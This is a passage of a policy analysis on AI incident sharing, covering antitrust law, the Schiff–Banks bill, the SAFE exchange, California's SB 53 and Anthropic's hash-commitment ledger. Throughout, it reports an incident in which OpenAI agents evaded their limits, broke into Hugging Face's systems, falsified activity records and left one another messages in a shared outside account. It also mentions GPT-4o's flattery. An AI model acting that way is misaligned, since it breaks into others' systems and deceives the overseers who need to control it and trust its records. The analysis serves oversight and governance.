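The Forum's arrangement depends on membership and contract, so it hides a report from outsiders, while the rival company that receives it can read it and promises not to misuse it. A cryptographic commitment would hide the report from everyone else until the developer opens it.

A promise of confidentiality has some legal force. US trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and an owner that discloses a secret under a duty of confidence normally keeps that protection. If a recipient leaks a report or builds a product from it, the sender can sue, but it has to notice the misuse and prove it. For example, a report might reveal that a certain way of rewarding teamwork makes agents more capable as well as harder to control. If a rival's agents improve six months later, the rival can plausibly claim that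 its own researchers had the same idea, and some of them may no longer remember where they got it.

Such a promise is a weak safeguard. For example, if a training detail is worth $50 million to a rival and the owner could prove misuse in one case out of ten, a purely self-interested rival would gain, on average, by breaking its word if the award were below $500 million. The Forum could presumably also expel the offender, which would then lose access to the other members' reports. This threat would deter misuse only to the extent that the reports are useful, and members may hold back the most useful ones under a voluntary agreement.

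A contract alone also does not commit a member to the text of a report in advance. The member can wait until it has decided which explanation is least damaging, then submit that one or nothing at all. Removing the sender's name would give little protection because there are only six members.

Companies outside the Forum receive no information through this channel. Just Security notes that these include SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, and all the smaller developers. Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist publicly asked OpenAI for a transcript of the Hugging Face attack, is also outside. A small membership makes confidentiality easier to maintain, but an incident can happen just as easily at a company that was not warned.

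### Why antitrust law applies to incident reports

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider whether the agreement had benefits. They judge most exchanges of information under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An exchange can break the law even if the companies never agree on a price, because knowing a rival's plans makes it easier to stop competing with it. A plaintiff can also use the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

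In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court considered an exchange of salary data between oil companies. It looked at how current and specific the data were, whether the public could also see them, and the structure of the market, since an exchange is more likely to harm competition where a few companies dominate. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so market structure weighs against an exchange between them.

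Different parts of one incident report can carry different legal risks. OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings reveals little about its prices or sales. But the news that its largest planned training run was on hold is current, specific information about future products. OpenAI published that fact, so customers learned it at the same time as competitors. If it had told only the other five Forum members, and one of them had then slowed its work, a plaintiff could have presented the exchange as the first step in a joint slowdown.

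The facts that carry the most antitrust risk are often ones a developer would want to keep secret anyway, such as release dates, computing budgets and plans for the next model. Leaving them out of incident reports reduces the antitrust risk and protects the developer's secrets. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information and to keep making decisions independently. Training methods can also be commercially valuable, but they are harder to leave out because they may have caused the incident.

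Agreements to delay a model carry more antitrust risk than exchanges of reports. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a plaintiff could characterise them as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Just Security warns that safety arguments still do badly under the rule of reason.

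Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage even lawful exchanges. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects other companies' models may need to warn them within days, but a lawyer has to study the facts of each exchange before approving it. Just Security reports that employees at leading developers often give this as a central reason for not collaborating more. Its article was written by people at the Law Reform Institute who contributed to the bill they recommend, and most of what the employees said was off the record. Meserole's request to Congress for clear antitrust guidance, especially on distillation, is public evidence of the same problem, although his members would also benefit from looser rules.

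The ways to get legal certainty are slow or narrow. The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration, but this often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees qualifying joint ventures a rule-of-reason analysis and limits the damages they might owe, but according to Just Security, its formal arrangements are a poor fit for fast-moving research. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes a stronger protection under the Defense Production Act for voluntary agreements that the President initiates. The Attorney General must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would do, and the government must ordinarily publish the text.

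### The withdrawn guidance on old and combined data

Until 2023, federal guidance gave companies fairly precise instructions for exchanging sensitive figures. In their 1996 *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care*, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that, except in extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge surveys of prices and wages that met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine figures from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25% of the weighted total. Readers also had to be unable to work out any one provider's figures. Lawyers in other industries relied on the statements too.

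The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A department official argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms meant old data might still have competitive value. In late 2024 both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which had treated historical and aggregated information as less worrying than current information about individual companies. The withdrawals did not make such exchanges illegal, but companies could no longer rely on the agencies' assurance about which ones were safe.

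The old test would have suited incident statistics better than incident reports. Its minimum was a number of providers, so one company could not have met it by filing several made-up reports. But the 25% limit would have been a problem for AI developers. If six companies had 12, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2 incidents in a quarter, the first would account for 40% of the total, and the survey would fail the test even with six participants. Developers can use cryptography to compute such a total without showing anyone the individual figures, but publishing the total would still raise the same legal question.

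A report on how one model failed cannot meet those conditions, because it is useful only if it is specific, and preferably recent. Under a three-month rule, other developers would have waited until mid-October to learn about the July attack on Hugging Face.

Guidance on cybersecurity offers a better model. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. They meant technical information, such as the signature of an attack, rather than prices or business plans. Congress added statutory protection the next year in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. That law doesn't mention AI models that escape their developers' control, but it may cover parts of a report that describe an ordinary software vulnerability.

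### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing was a coincidence, since a House version dates from June. Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the text goes further. It defines a covered risk as the potential for AI to do one of six things:

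- be stolen, distilled, weaponised or secretly developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten security or public health
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down
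- improve itself or other AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these consequences
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries.

Because the definition depends on potential harm, it includes near misses. The fourth item fits the Hugging Face incident well because the agents evaded the limits OpenAI had set and some falsified records of their activity. GPT-4o's flattery would probably fall outside all six items. EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email extract confidential data from Microsoft's assistant, might also fall outside them unless someone could link it to a larger danger or a hostile state. Developers could still share reports on those incidents under existing law, but without the new protection.

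The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce such a risk. In both cases the company must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though the definition allows an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve another purpose. A report that mentions a release date in passing might still qualify, but one that attaches a product schedule probably wouldn't.

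For exchanges of information, the bill also requires good faith, and it rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. A company that receives a report can claim the exemption only if it uses the report for a security purpose and has "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. For instance, it could let only a safety team open the report and log who opened each file. But the people who train agents need to know that teaching agents to cooperate can also teach them to communicate without permission, and those same people could use that knowledge to build a better product, so no internal barrier can completely separate the two uses.

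A company that claims the exemption would have to prove by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the exemption requires. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so it would help a defendant win a case but wouldn't prevent anyone from bringing one. If a developer published a commitment to each report on the day it shared the report, it could later open the commitment in court to show exactly what the file contained. That would not prove why the developer sent the file, or that it shared nothing else by telephone.

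Before coordinating a delay, companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need approval. According to the sponsors' summary, companies must give notice before "any coordinated action", but the text requires it only for delays and other limits on AI. Companies could exchange incident reports without notice, so an exchange might leave no official record. The notices would be exempt from public records requests, and rivals outside the agreement would have to infer a delay from a late product release.

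If the companies fail to prove their defence, the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. Even if they prove it, the exemption would not protect them from an injunction if the Attorney General shows that their actions are reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. That could matter if several cautious developers agreed to wait while a less careful one went ahead.

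### Progress through Congress

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. PolicyRisk's page on the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists the standalone version, S. 5105, as introduced. The bill's supporters have also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill.

Representative Bob Latta drafted the House text in June as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have sent notices to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Schiff and Banks filed a similar amendment in the Senate on 13 July. According to that day's *Congressional Record*, it was "ordered to lie on the table", the usual status of a filed amendment that senators have not yet considered. Both early versions protected exchanges of information for planning a delay. The July bill goes considerably further by also protecting the agreement to delay.

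A Senate vote to begin debating its defence bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, while the House passed its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In mid-September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said the antitrust measure was now part of the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The public documents confirm that lawmakers proposed the exemption, but not that either chamber adopted it.

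By early December, House and Senate negotiators were close to a final text. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had agreed to include three measures on chip exports and might release the whole package within days. Until they do, it is unconfirmed whether the package includes the antitrust exemption. The exemption is modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it. The House bill would keep the law in force through 2035.

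### Whether developers need an exemption

The argument became public in September. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower frontier development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his proposal for a narrow waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety without risking accusations of collusion. Three days later, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the talks to cooperation between airlines. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report that the companies were also planning an industry standards body. They have not disclosed whether they exchanged any incident reports.

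Amodei and Lehane may disagree less than it appears, because "coordinating on safety" can mean either telling a rival how one's agents escaped or agreeing with it to train more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei thought a waiver was necessary for coordinating on pace. Lehane's airline comparison fits incident reports best, since airlines that exchange safety data don't usually agree to fly less.

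Current and former antitrust officials mostly doubt that an exemption is necessary. Stanley Woodward, head of the Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could allow safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which he compared to digging a moat against new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse".

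Ferguson's objection is strongest against a broad exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If the leading companies could decide together when to release new models, they might protect their own position along with the public. Sharing an explanation of why a monitoring system failed seems much less likely to exclude a smaller competitor, unless the leading companies share it only among themselves. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect smaller developers that take part in an exchange, but it would not require anyone to include them.

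Supporters of the bill, who include Google, reply that an official's opinion cannot bind a private plaintiff or a state. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes one such private suit, filed soon afterward by four consumers, which alleges that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. These are only allegations, and they concern a slowdown, not an exchange of incident reports, but a cautious company lawyer might now hesitate to approve a call between two safety teams.

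For incident reports alone, new agency guidance would probably remove much of that hesitation, and Mondaq reports that the Justice Department is considering issuing some. Useful guidance would need to cover failures of a company's own models and the training details that explain them, which were outside the scope of the 2014 statement on cyber threats. The agencies could issue it without waiting for Congress. Companies could still face private lawsuits, and the older worry that a rival will learn too much from a report would remain.

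## Reporting through an intermediary: the SAFE proposal and California's law

The Forum's members send reports directly to one another, so a sender has to trust every recipient. The sender could instead trust one intermediary to read the full report in confidence and pass on only what others need. A group of technology companies proposed such an exchange in August 2026. In California, developers must already report their most serious incidents to a state office, which is a different kind of intermediary.

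### Members' duties under the SAFE draft

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face, to develop open tools for AI security. By August the alliance had more than 120 member organisations, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. On 4 August the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. The foundation invited public comments on the draft.

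Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three events that members would have to report: an AI system getting into another organisation's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses. An agent's mistaken belief that its surroundings were simulated "does not remove the duty to report" the incident. Without that rule, a developer could have argued that the July attack was only a test that went wrong.

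The deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive both describe, come in stages:

- as soon as possible, the member notifies the organisations affected
- within 72 hours, it tells customers about any credible exposure of their data
- within four business days, it sends SAFE a first, confidential report
- within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary factual report, subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints"
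- within 90 days, it gives an update on the remedy.

If this schedule had applied to OpenAI from 20 July, when it discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack, it would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 24 July and publish a preliminary one by 19 August. OpenAI published its full account a week after the August deadline, so it would have met that deadline only if its short July announcement counts as a preliminary report. The near-miss rule might have made a bigger difference, because a report on the warning signs of late May could have alerted other developers six weeks before the attack. But a deadline helps only if someone at the company recognises the event as reportable, and even in late June OpenAI's on-call staff saw no reason to stop the run.

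Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. An agent that tests a boundary and fails leaves no victim who might publicise the attempt. He also points out that existing channels for reporting software flaws are designed for problems that can be patched, while an agent's misconduct may have no single fix.

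Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, tool calls, permissions and credentials. OpenAI was most careful with much of this material when it let METR investigate. The published descriptions of SAFE don't make clear how much of it a member would hand over. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent is its "flight recorder", and that cybersecurity experts should get access to it after an accident. If SAFE adopted that view, a member would be trusting those experts with its capability secrets as well as information about its failures.

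SAFE would look for control failures that recur across incidents and publish recommendations, possibly including reusable tests and detection rules. Members would therefore learn from one another's reports mostly through SAFE's analysis. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", which leaves open whether they would see individual reports.

### A proposal without the largest developers

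The SAFE exchange still appears to be a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a current request for comments. The Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation that month. In December, Nvidia released a toolkit for assessing the risks of AI models, developed with Microsoft and other Alliance partners, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* does not mention SAFE among the announcements.

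Its larger problem is that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members of the alliance, although Microsoft is, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Without those four, the exchange could have learned of most of the agent incidents that prompted it only from the victims. Asked whether members would share with rivals, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that a company will always ask whether sharing is best for itself, but he pointed to the number of members and the hundreds of companies waiting for approval. Those numbers are weak evidence that members would share, since a company risks much less by joining an alliance than by admitting a failure.

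Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body of their own by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* says the body would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. If both plans succeed, the companies that build the most capable models and many of the companies that use them could follow separate reporting rules.

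### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computational operations. As enacted, it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

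The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" refers to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
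- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the fourth covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because some agents falsified records of their activity and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the attack did not materially increase a catastrophic risk. There would be little dispute that SAFE covers the attack, because the agents plainly entered another company's systems without authorisation. GPT-4o's flattery would probably fall outside both schemes.

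The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a rival cannot obtain one by filing a request. The Office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security when doing so. From 1 January 2027 it must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, which may be the only information about them that other developers see. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

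New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days.

### Sharing with peers and reporting to an authority

In a May 2026 paper, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes voluntary information sharing, in which the two sides decide together what is useful, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. A developer can also share information with a government, for instance by briefing an agency on early findings from its own tests, so the recipient alone does not determine whether a disclosure is sharing or reporting.

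The risks of reporting an incident depend on who receives the report. A rival can use training details to improve its own product. A regulator has no product to improve, so a developer can more safely tell it how it trained the model, but the regulator, unlike a rival, may open an investigation or impose a fine. Kolt and colleagues had these differences in mind when they proposed sending technical details only to governments. An authority needs to know who was responsible and whether the danger is over, whereas another developer mainly needs to know the cause and the fix, and can usually do without the responsible company's name.

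SB 53 requires reporting in the strict sense. SAFE would combine reporting with voluntary sharing, because a company could choose whether to join but would then have fixed duties and deadlines. A member would also face risks from both competitors, who would help run the exchange, and regulators, who would keep their powers.

### Anonymity among five developers

Removing the sender's name works well when many people could have sent the report. The Linux Foundation offers NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for SAFE. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send it accounts of unsafe situations, and it has received more than a million reports, according to TinyFish's unsigned newsletter item *flight recorders without immunity*. A pilot who admits to misreading an altitude could be any of a great many pilots. But very few companies train models large enough to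 fall under SB 53.

Suppose there are five developers, A to E, each equally likely to have had an incident. A summary says that in May a coding agent that customers were using evaded its monitoring. All five had models in use in May, so the month alone excludes none of them. Only A, B and C have ever sold coding agents, so the model type alone leaves three candidates. But A launched its agent in August and C withdrew its own in March, so the two facts together leave only B. An official who checked each fact separately would have found both safe to publish.

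Competitors can also identify the sender more easily than the public can. If the summary gave only the model type, an outsider would put the chance that B was the sender at one in three, but C would put it at one in two because it knows that it wasn't the sender itself. Denials can also expose the sender. If a journalist calls all five companies and four truthfully say that it wasn't them, the fifth reveals itself by declining to comment.

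In a group of 120 reporters with the same proportions, knowing the model type would narrow the candidates to 72, and also knowing the month would narrow them to 24. SAFE could offer similar anonymity for an incident at a company that only uses an AI agent, but not for one caused by how a developer trained its model, because only a few members train large models.

Aggregation does not help much when there are few reports. If California receives only one in a year, the annual total describes a single incident. The withdrawn antitrust guidance on surveys required at least five contributors to each statistic, but SB 53 sets no such minimum. The Office could protect B by saying only that "an AI agent evaded monitoring this year", which could refer to any of the five developers, but they would learn almost nothing from it.

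Publishing a remedy without describing the incident that prompted it would be more useful. After an attack like the one in July, an intermediary could release a test that checks whether supposedly isolated agents can leave messages for one another in a shared outside account. Other developers could run the test without knowing when the incident occurred or which model was involved. If the intermediary released several tests at once, including some from its own research, it would be harder to trace any of them to a particular company. SAFE's plan for reusable tests and detection rules is therefore better suited to a small industry than California's annual summary.

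### The case for an intermediary

Whoever writes such a test must read the full report, and an intermediary can do so without being the sender's competitor. It can also request the logs and check whether they support the developer's explanation, which a commitment cannot do. An intermediary could also enforce Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule, because it could distinguish serious reports from trivial ones.

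An intermediary can connect reports that mean little separately. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not match their evidence until four days after Hugging Face's announcement, partly through a storage account that appeared in both companies' records. If OpenAI had reported its agents' earlier use of outside services and included that account, an intermediary with both companies' records might have found the match sooner, without showing either company the other's logs.

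An intermediary with a dated copy of the first report also makes it harder for a developer to change its account later. People who don't trust the intermediary would still need a published commitment, which would also expose any change the intermediary made to the text.

### The case against: leaks, courts and capture

A collection of logs, credentials and details of unfixed flaws from many companies would be a valuable target for attackers. SAFE could reduce this risk by leaving the logs with each member and storing only a hash, which would be enough to detect later changes. Its analysts would still need to see some of the logs and could leak what they read.

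A report could also get out through the courts. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and argues that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand records kept for the industry's benefit. Axios confirms that SAFE offers no safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. The objection is a good one, though TinyFish implies that SAFE would create the exposure. A company that expects a lawsuit must usually preserve relevant evidence anyway. SAFE would add to its risk mainly by making it keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted before anyone thought of suing, and by giving the plaintiff a second source of records.

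The aviation system deals with this problem through law. NASA receives the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally may not use them against the people who sent them. That protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Boitano's flight recorders belong to accident investigation, a separate process with different rules, so SAFE's backers are borrowing from two systems. The near misses in the SAFE draft resemble the events that pilots report to NASA. An agent that has broken into another company is closer to an accident, for which the aviation model offers no immunity.

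California exempts the reports from public-records requests, but the exemption does not by itself prevent a court from ordering their disclosure, and it does not bar the state from acting on them. An escrow that kept each report sealed until a second one matched it would reduce what a court or a thief could obtain, but analysts would have less to learn from in the meantime.

The last danger is that members come to control the intermediary. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the Alliance, and welcomed the move to a neutral host. The draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings. But Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so two of the five named drafters may soon belong to one company, which also sells chips to many of the developers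 whose failures SAFE would examine. The Alliance argues publicly that open models are essential to secure AI, so a developer of closed models could reasonably worry that SAFE would use that developer's incidents to support the argument, even if the analysts were fair. A state office has no product to promote, but it has less expertise in AI agents than the companies it would be checking.

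## Anthropic's public ledger of hash commitments

Anthropic runs a public ledger of hash commitments to security flaws that its AI model Claude has found in other people's software. The ledger does not cover incidents involving Anthropic's own models, but it is relevant to incident sharing as a working commit-and-reveal system run by an AI developer, with more than 7,000 entries. Anyone with a computer can check an opened entry, whereas an intermediary can vouch for a report only to people who trust the intermediary.

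### The fifteen hashes of April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes few of the flaws in detail, because more than 99% were still unfixed. So that readers could check the rest later, it lists the SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents Anthropic already held. Seven were written reports and eight were proofs of concept, meaning files that demonstrate an attack. The headings above the hashes give only the kind of target, such as a web browser or a smartphone's lock screen.

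Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August. Outsiders cannot calculate the deadline for most of the hashes, because the post does not date the reports and Anthropic was still sending some of them. In its launch announcement, Anthropic instead promised to reveal the specifics "after a fix is in place". Only the first promise requires Anthropic to publish the document if the flaw is never fixed.

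Anthropic had apparently opened none of the 15 commitments by 17 July, 101 days after the post. All still appeared as hashes, and the edit note recorded only a change to the list of authors. This isn't conclusive, because Anthropic could have attached a link to a hash without changing the visible text. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has opened any since the August limit. One of the 15 covers a flaw in a cryptography library that became public on the morning of the post, so Anthropic had less reason to keep that document closed for long.

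A reader needs the original file to verify an April commitment, even if the same flaw has been disclosed elsewhere. Anthropic used a 224-bit hash of a particular file for each April commitment, whereas it uses a 512-bit hash of a structured record for each ledger entry.

Carlini and colleagues explained that the scheme relies on preimage resistance, the difficulty of working back from a hash to its input. Hiding also requires that nobody can guess the document, which is easily met by long reports and exploit programs. Binding depends instead on collision resistance.

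They also acknowledged that the hashes prove nothing about the contents, since the files "could be empty". A reader can rule out an empty file, because its 224-bit SHA-3 hash is always the same, begins with 6b4e0342, and matches none of the 15. But a reader couldn't tell the hash of a file full of nonsense from the hash of a real exploit.

### How an entry is built and revealed

Anthropic opened the ledger on 22 May. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) quoted its first totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a public security mailing list. Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and listed 7,349 entries.

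Claude first identifies a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings directly to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets out how it turns a finding into a commitment. It puts the details into a JSON document, a text file made of named fields, and hashes the file with SHA-3-512. The fields are:

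- the finding's identifier, the project and the time the record was created
- the title, the class of bug, its location and the version of the code
- the time of discovery
- the severity ratings of Claude and the security firm
- the description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw
- a SHA-256 hash of the proof of concept.

Anthropic enters "null" for any value it doesn't know or chooses not to commit to. The document is canonical, which means its fields are in alphabetical order, with no spaces between elements, in a standard text encoding. Without such rules, two people could record the same finding and get different hashes.

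Readers see more of an entry as it moves through three stages:

1. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, the ledger shows only the hash and the commitment date.
2. Once Anthropic has sent the report, it adds the entry's status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure window closes, it adds the identifier, the project and the class of bug, with a link to a page about the finding.

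The last step normally includes the JSON document itself, which is the opening in the cryptographic sense.

### Checking an opened finding

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a software library that encrypts internet connections. A malformed certificate could make the library copy 64 bytes from a piece of memory that held only 8, which might crash the program or expose neighbouring data. To verify the entry, a reader downloads the JSON file, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and checks that all 128 hexadecimal digits match the ledger's value, which begins f35e4f410ec5.

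The reader must hash exactly the right bytes. The copy displayed on the page has line breaks and indentation, which would change the hash. The steps for reproducing the flaw also contain arrows, and a program that converted them into numeric codes would produce a different hash, even though the text would mean the same thing.

A match proves that the description and the other fields are the ones Anthropic hashed, but the hash doesn't cover everything on the page. The page shows that a security firm rated the flaw "high", but that field is null in the JSON document because the document preserves the ratings as they stood when Anthropic computed the hash. The proof-of-concept field is also null, so the hash doesn't prove which demonstration file Anthropic had, if any.

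Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains one of the most serious findings, which is that an attacker could forge a certificate that wolfSSL would accept for any website. Anthropic dates the reveal to 2 June, but on 1 December it was still withholding the JSON document because the document refers to other findings that remain secret. Readers can judge from the explanation whether the attack makes sense, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it is the text Anthropic committed to.

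This problem arises because Anthropic used one hash for the whole document, so it must open everything or nothing. If it had committed to each field separately, with a nonce for each, it could have opened every field except those that mention the undisclosed findings. Incident reports would often have the same problem, because the cause of a failure may involve a model that the developer has not announced.

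### How well the hashes hide their contents

Neither the field list nor the opened documents contain a nonce, so a closed entry stays secret only if nobody can guess the document's exact text.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* offers a good test, because the document is so sparse. It concerns another wolfSSL flaw, has 15 fields and leaves six of them null. The description is a single sentence. Suppose that a rival has somehow guessed the project, bug class, ratings, title and description word for word. Two unknown values remain:

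- The identifier ends in eight characters, which appear to come from an alphabet of 32 symbols. If Anthropic draws them at random, there are 32^8, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities.
- The creation time is precise to the second. If the rival knows the day, which the discovery date in the ledger may well give away, there are 86,400 possibilities.

The rival would have to search

32^8 × 86,400 ≈ 9.5 × 10^16

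documents. At a billion hashes a second, this takes about three years, or 26 hours with a thousand machines. A document of this length takes longer to hash than a short one, so the real search would probably be somewhat slower, but a determined attacker could still afford it.

The wording adds a good deal of protection, because a rival with no inside information is unlikely to guess it exactly. If the title and description contain ten places where the writer could have chosen among four phrasings, there are 4^10, or about a million, versions. The search would then take a thousand machines around 3,000 years. Longer documents are even harder to guess, and an entry that includes the hash of a proof of concept is practically impossible to guess without the file.

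It offers much less protection against someone with a leaked draft. Anthropic asks people to quote the identifier when they write to it about a finding, so the identifier also appears in correspondence with maintainers. Someone with the final wording, the ratings and the identifier would need to try only the possible creation times. At a billion hashes a second, trying a full day of possible times would take less than a tenth of a millisecond. A match with the ledger would confirm that the leaked text was genuine.

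Confirming that a leak is genuine does little extra harm with software flaws, since an attacker can test a leaked flaw anyway. A rival has no such test for an incident report. If a draft leaks in which a developer blames its own training method, the rival may doubt it, but a hash without a nonce would let the rival confirm that the draft is genuine. Anthropic could prevent this by adding one more field with a random 128-bit value and leaving that value out of drafts and correspondence.

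### Withdrawn and edited entries

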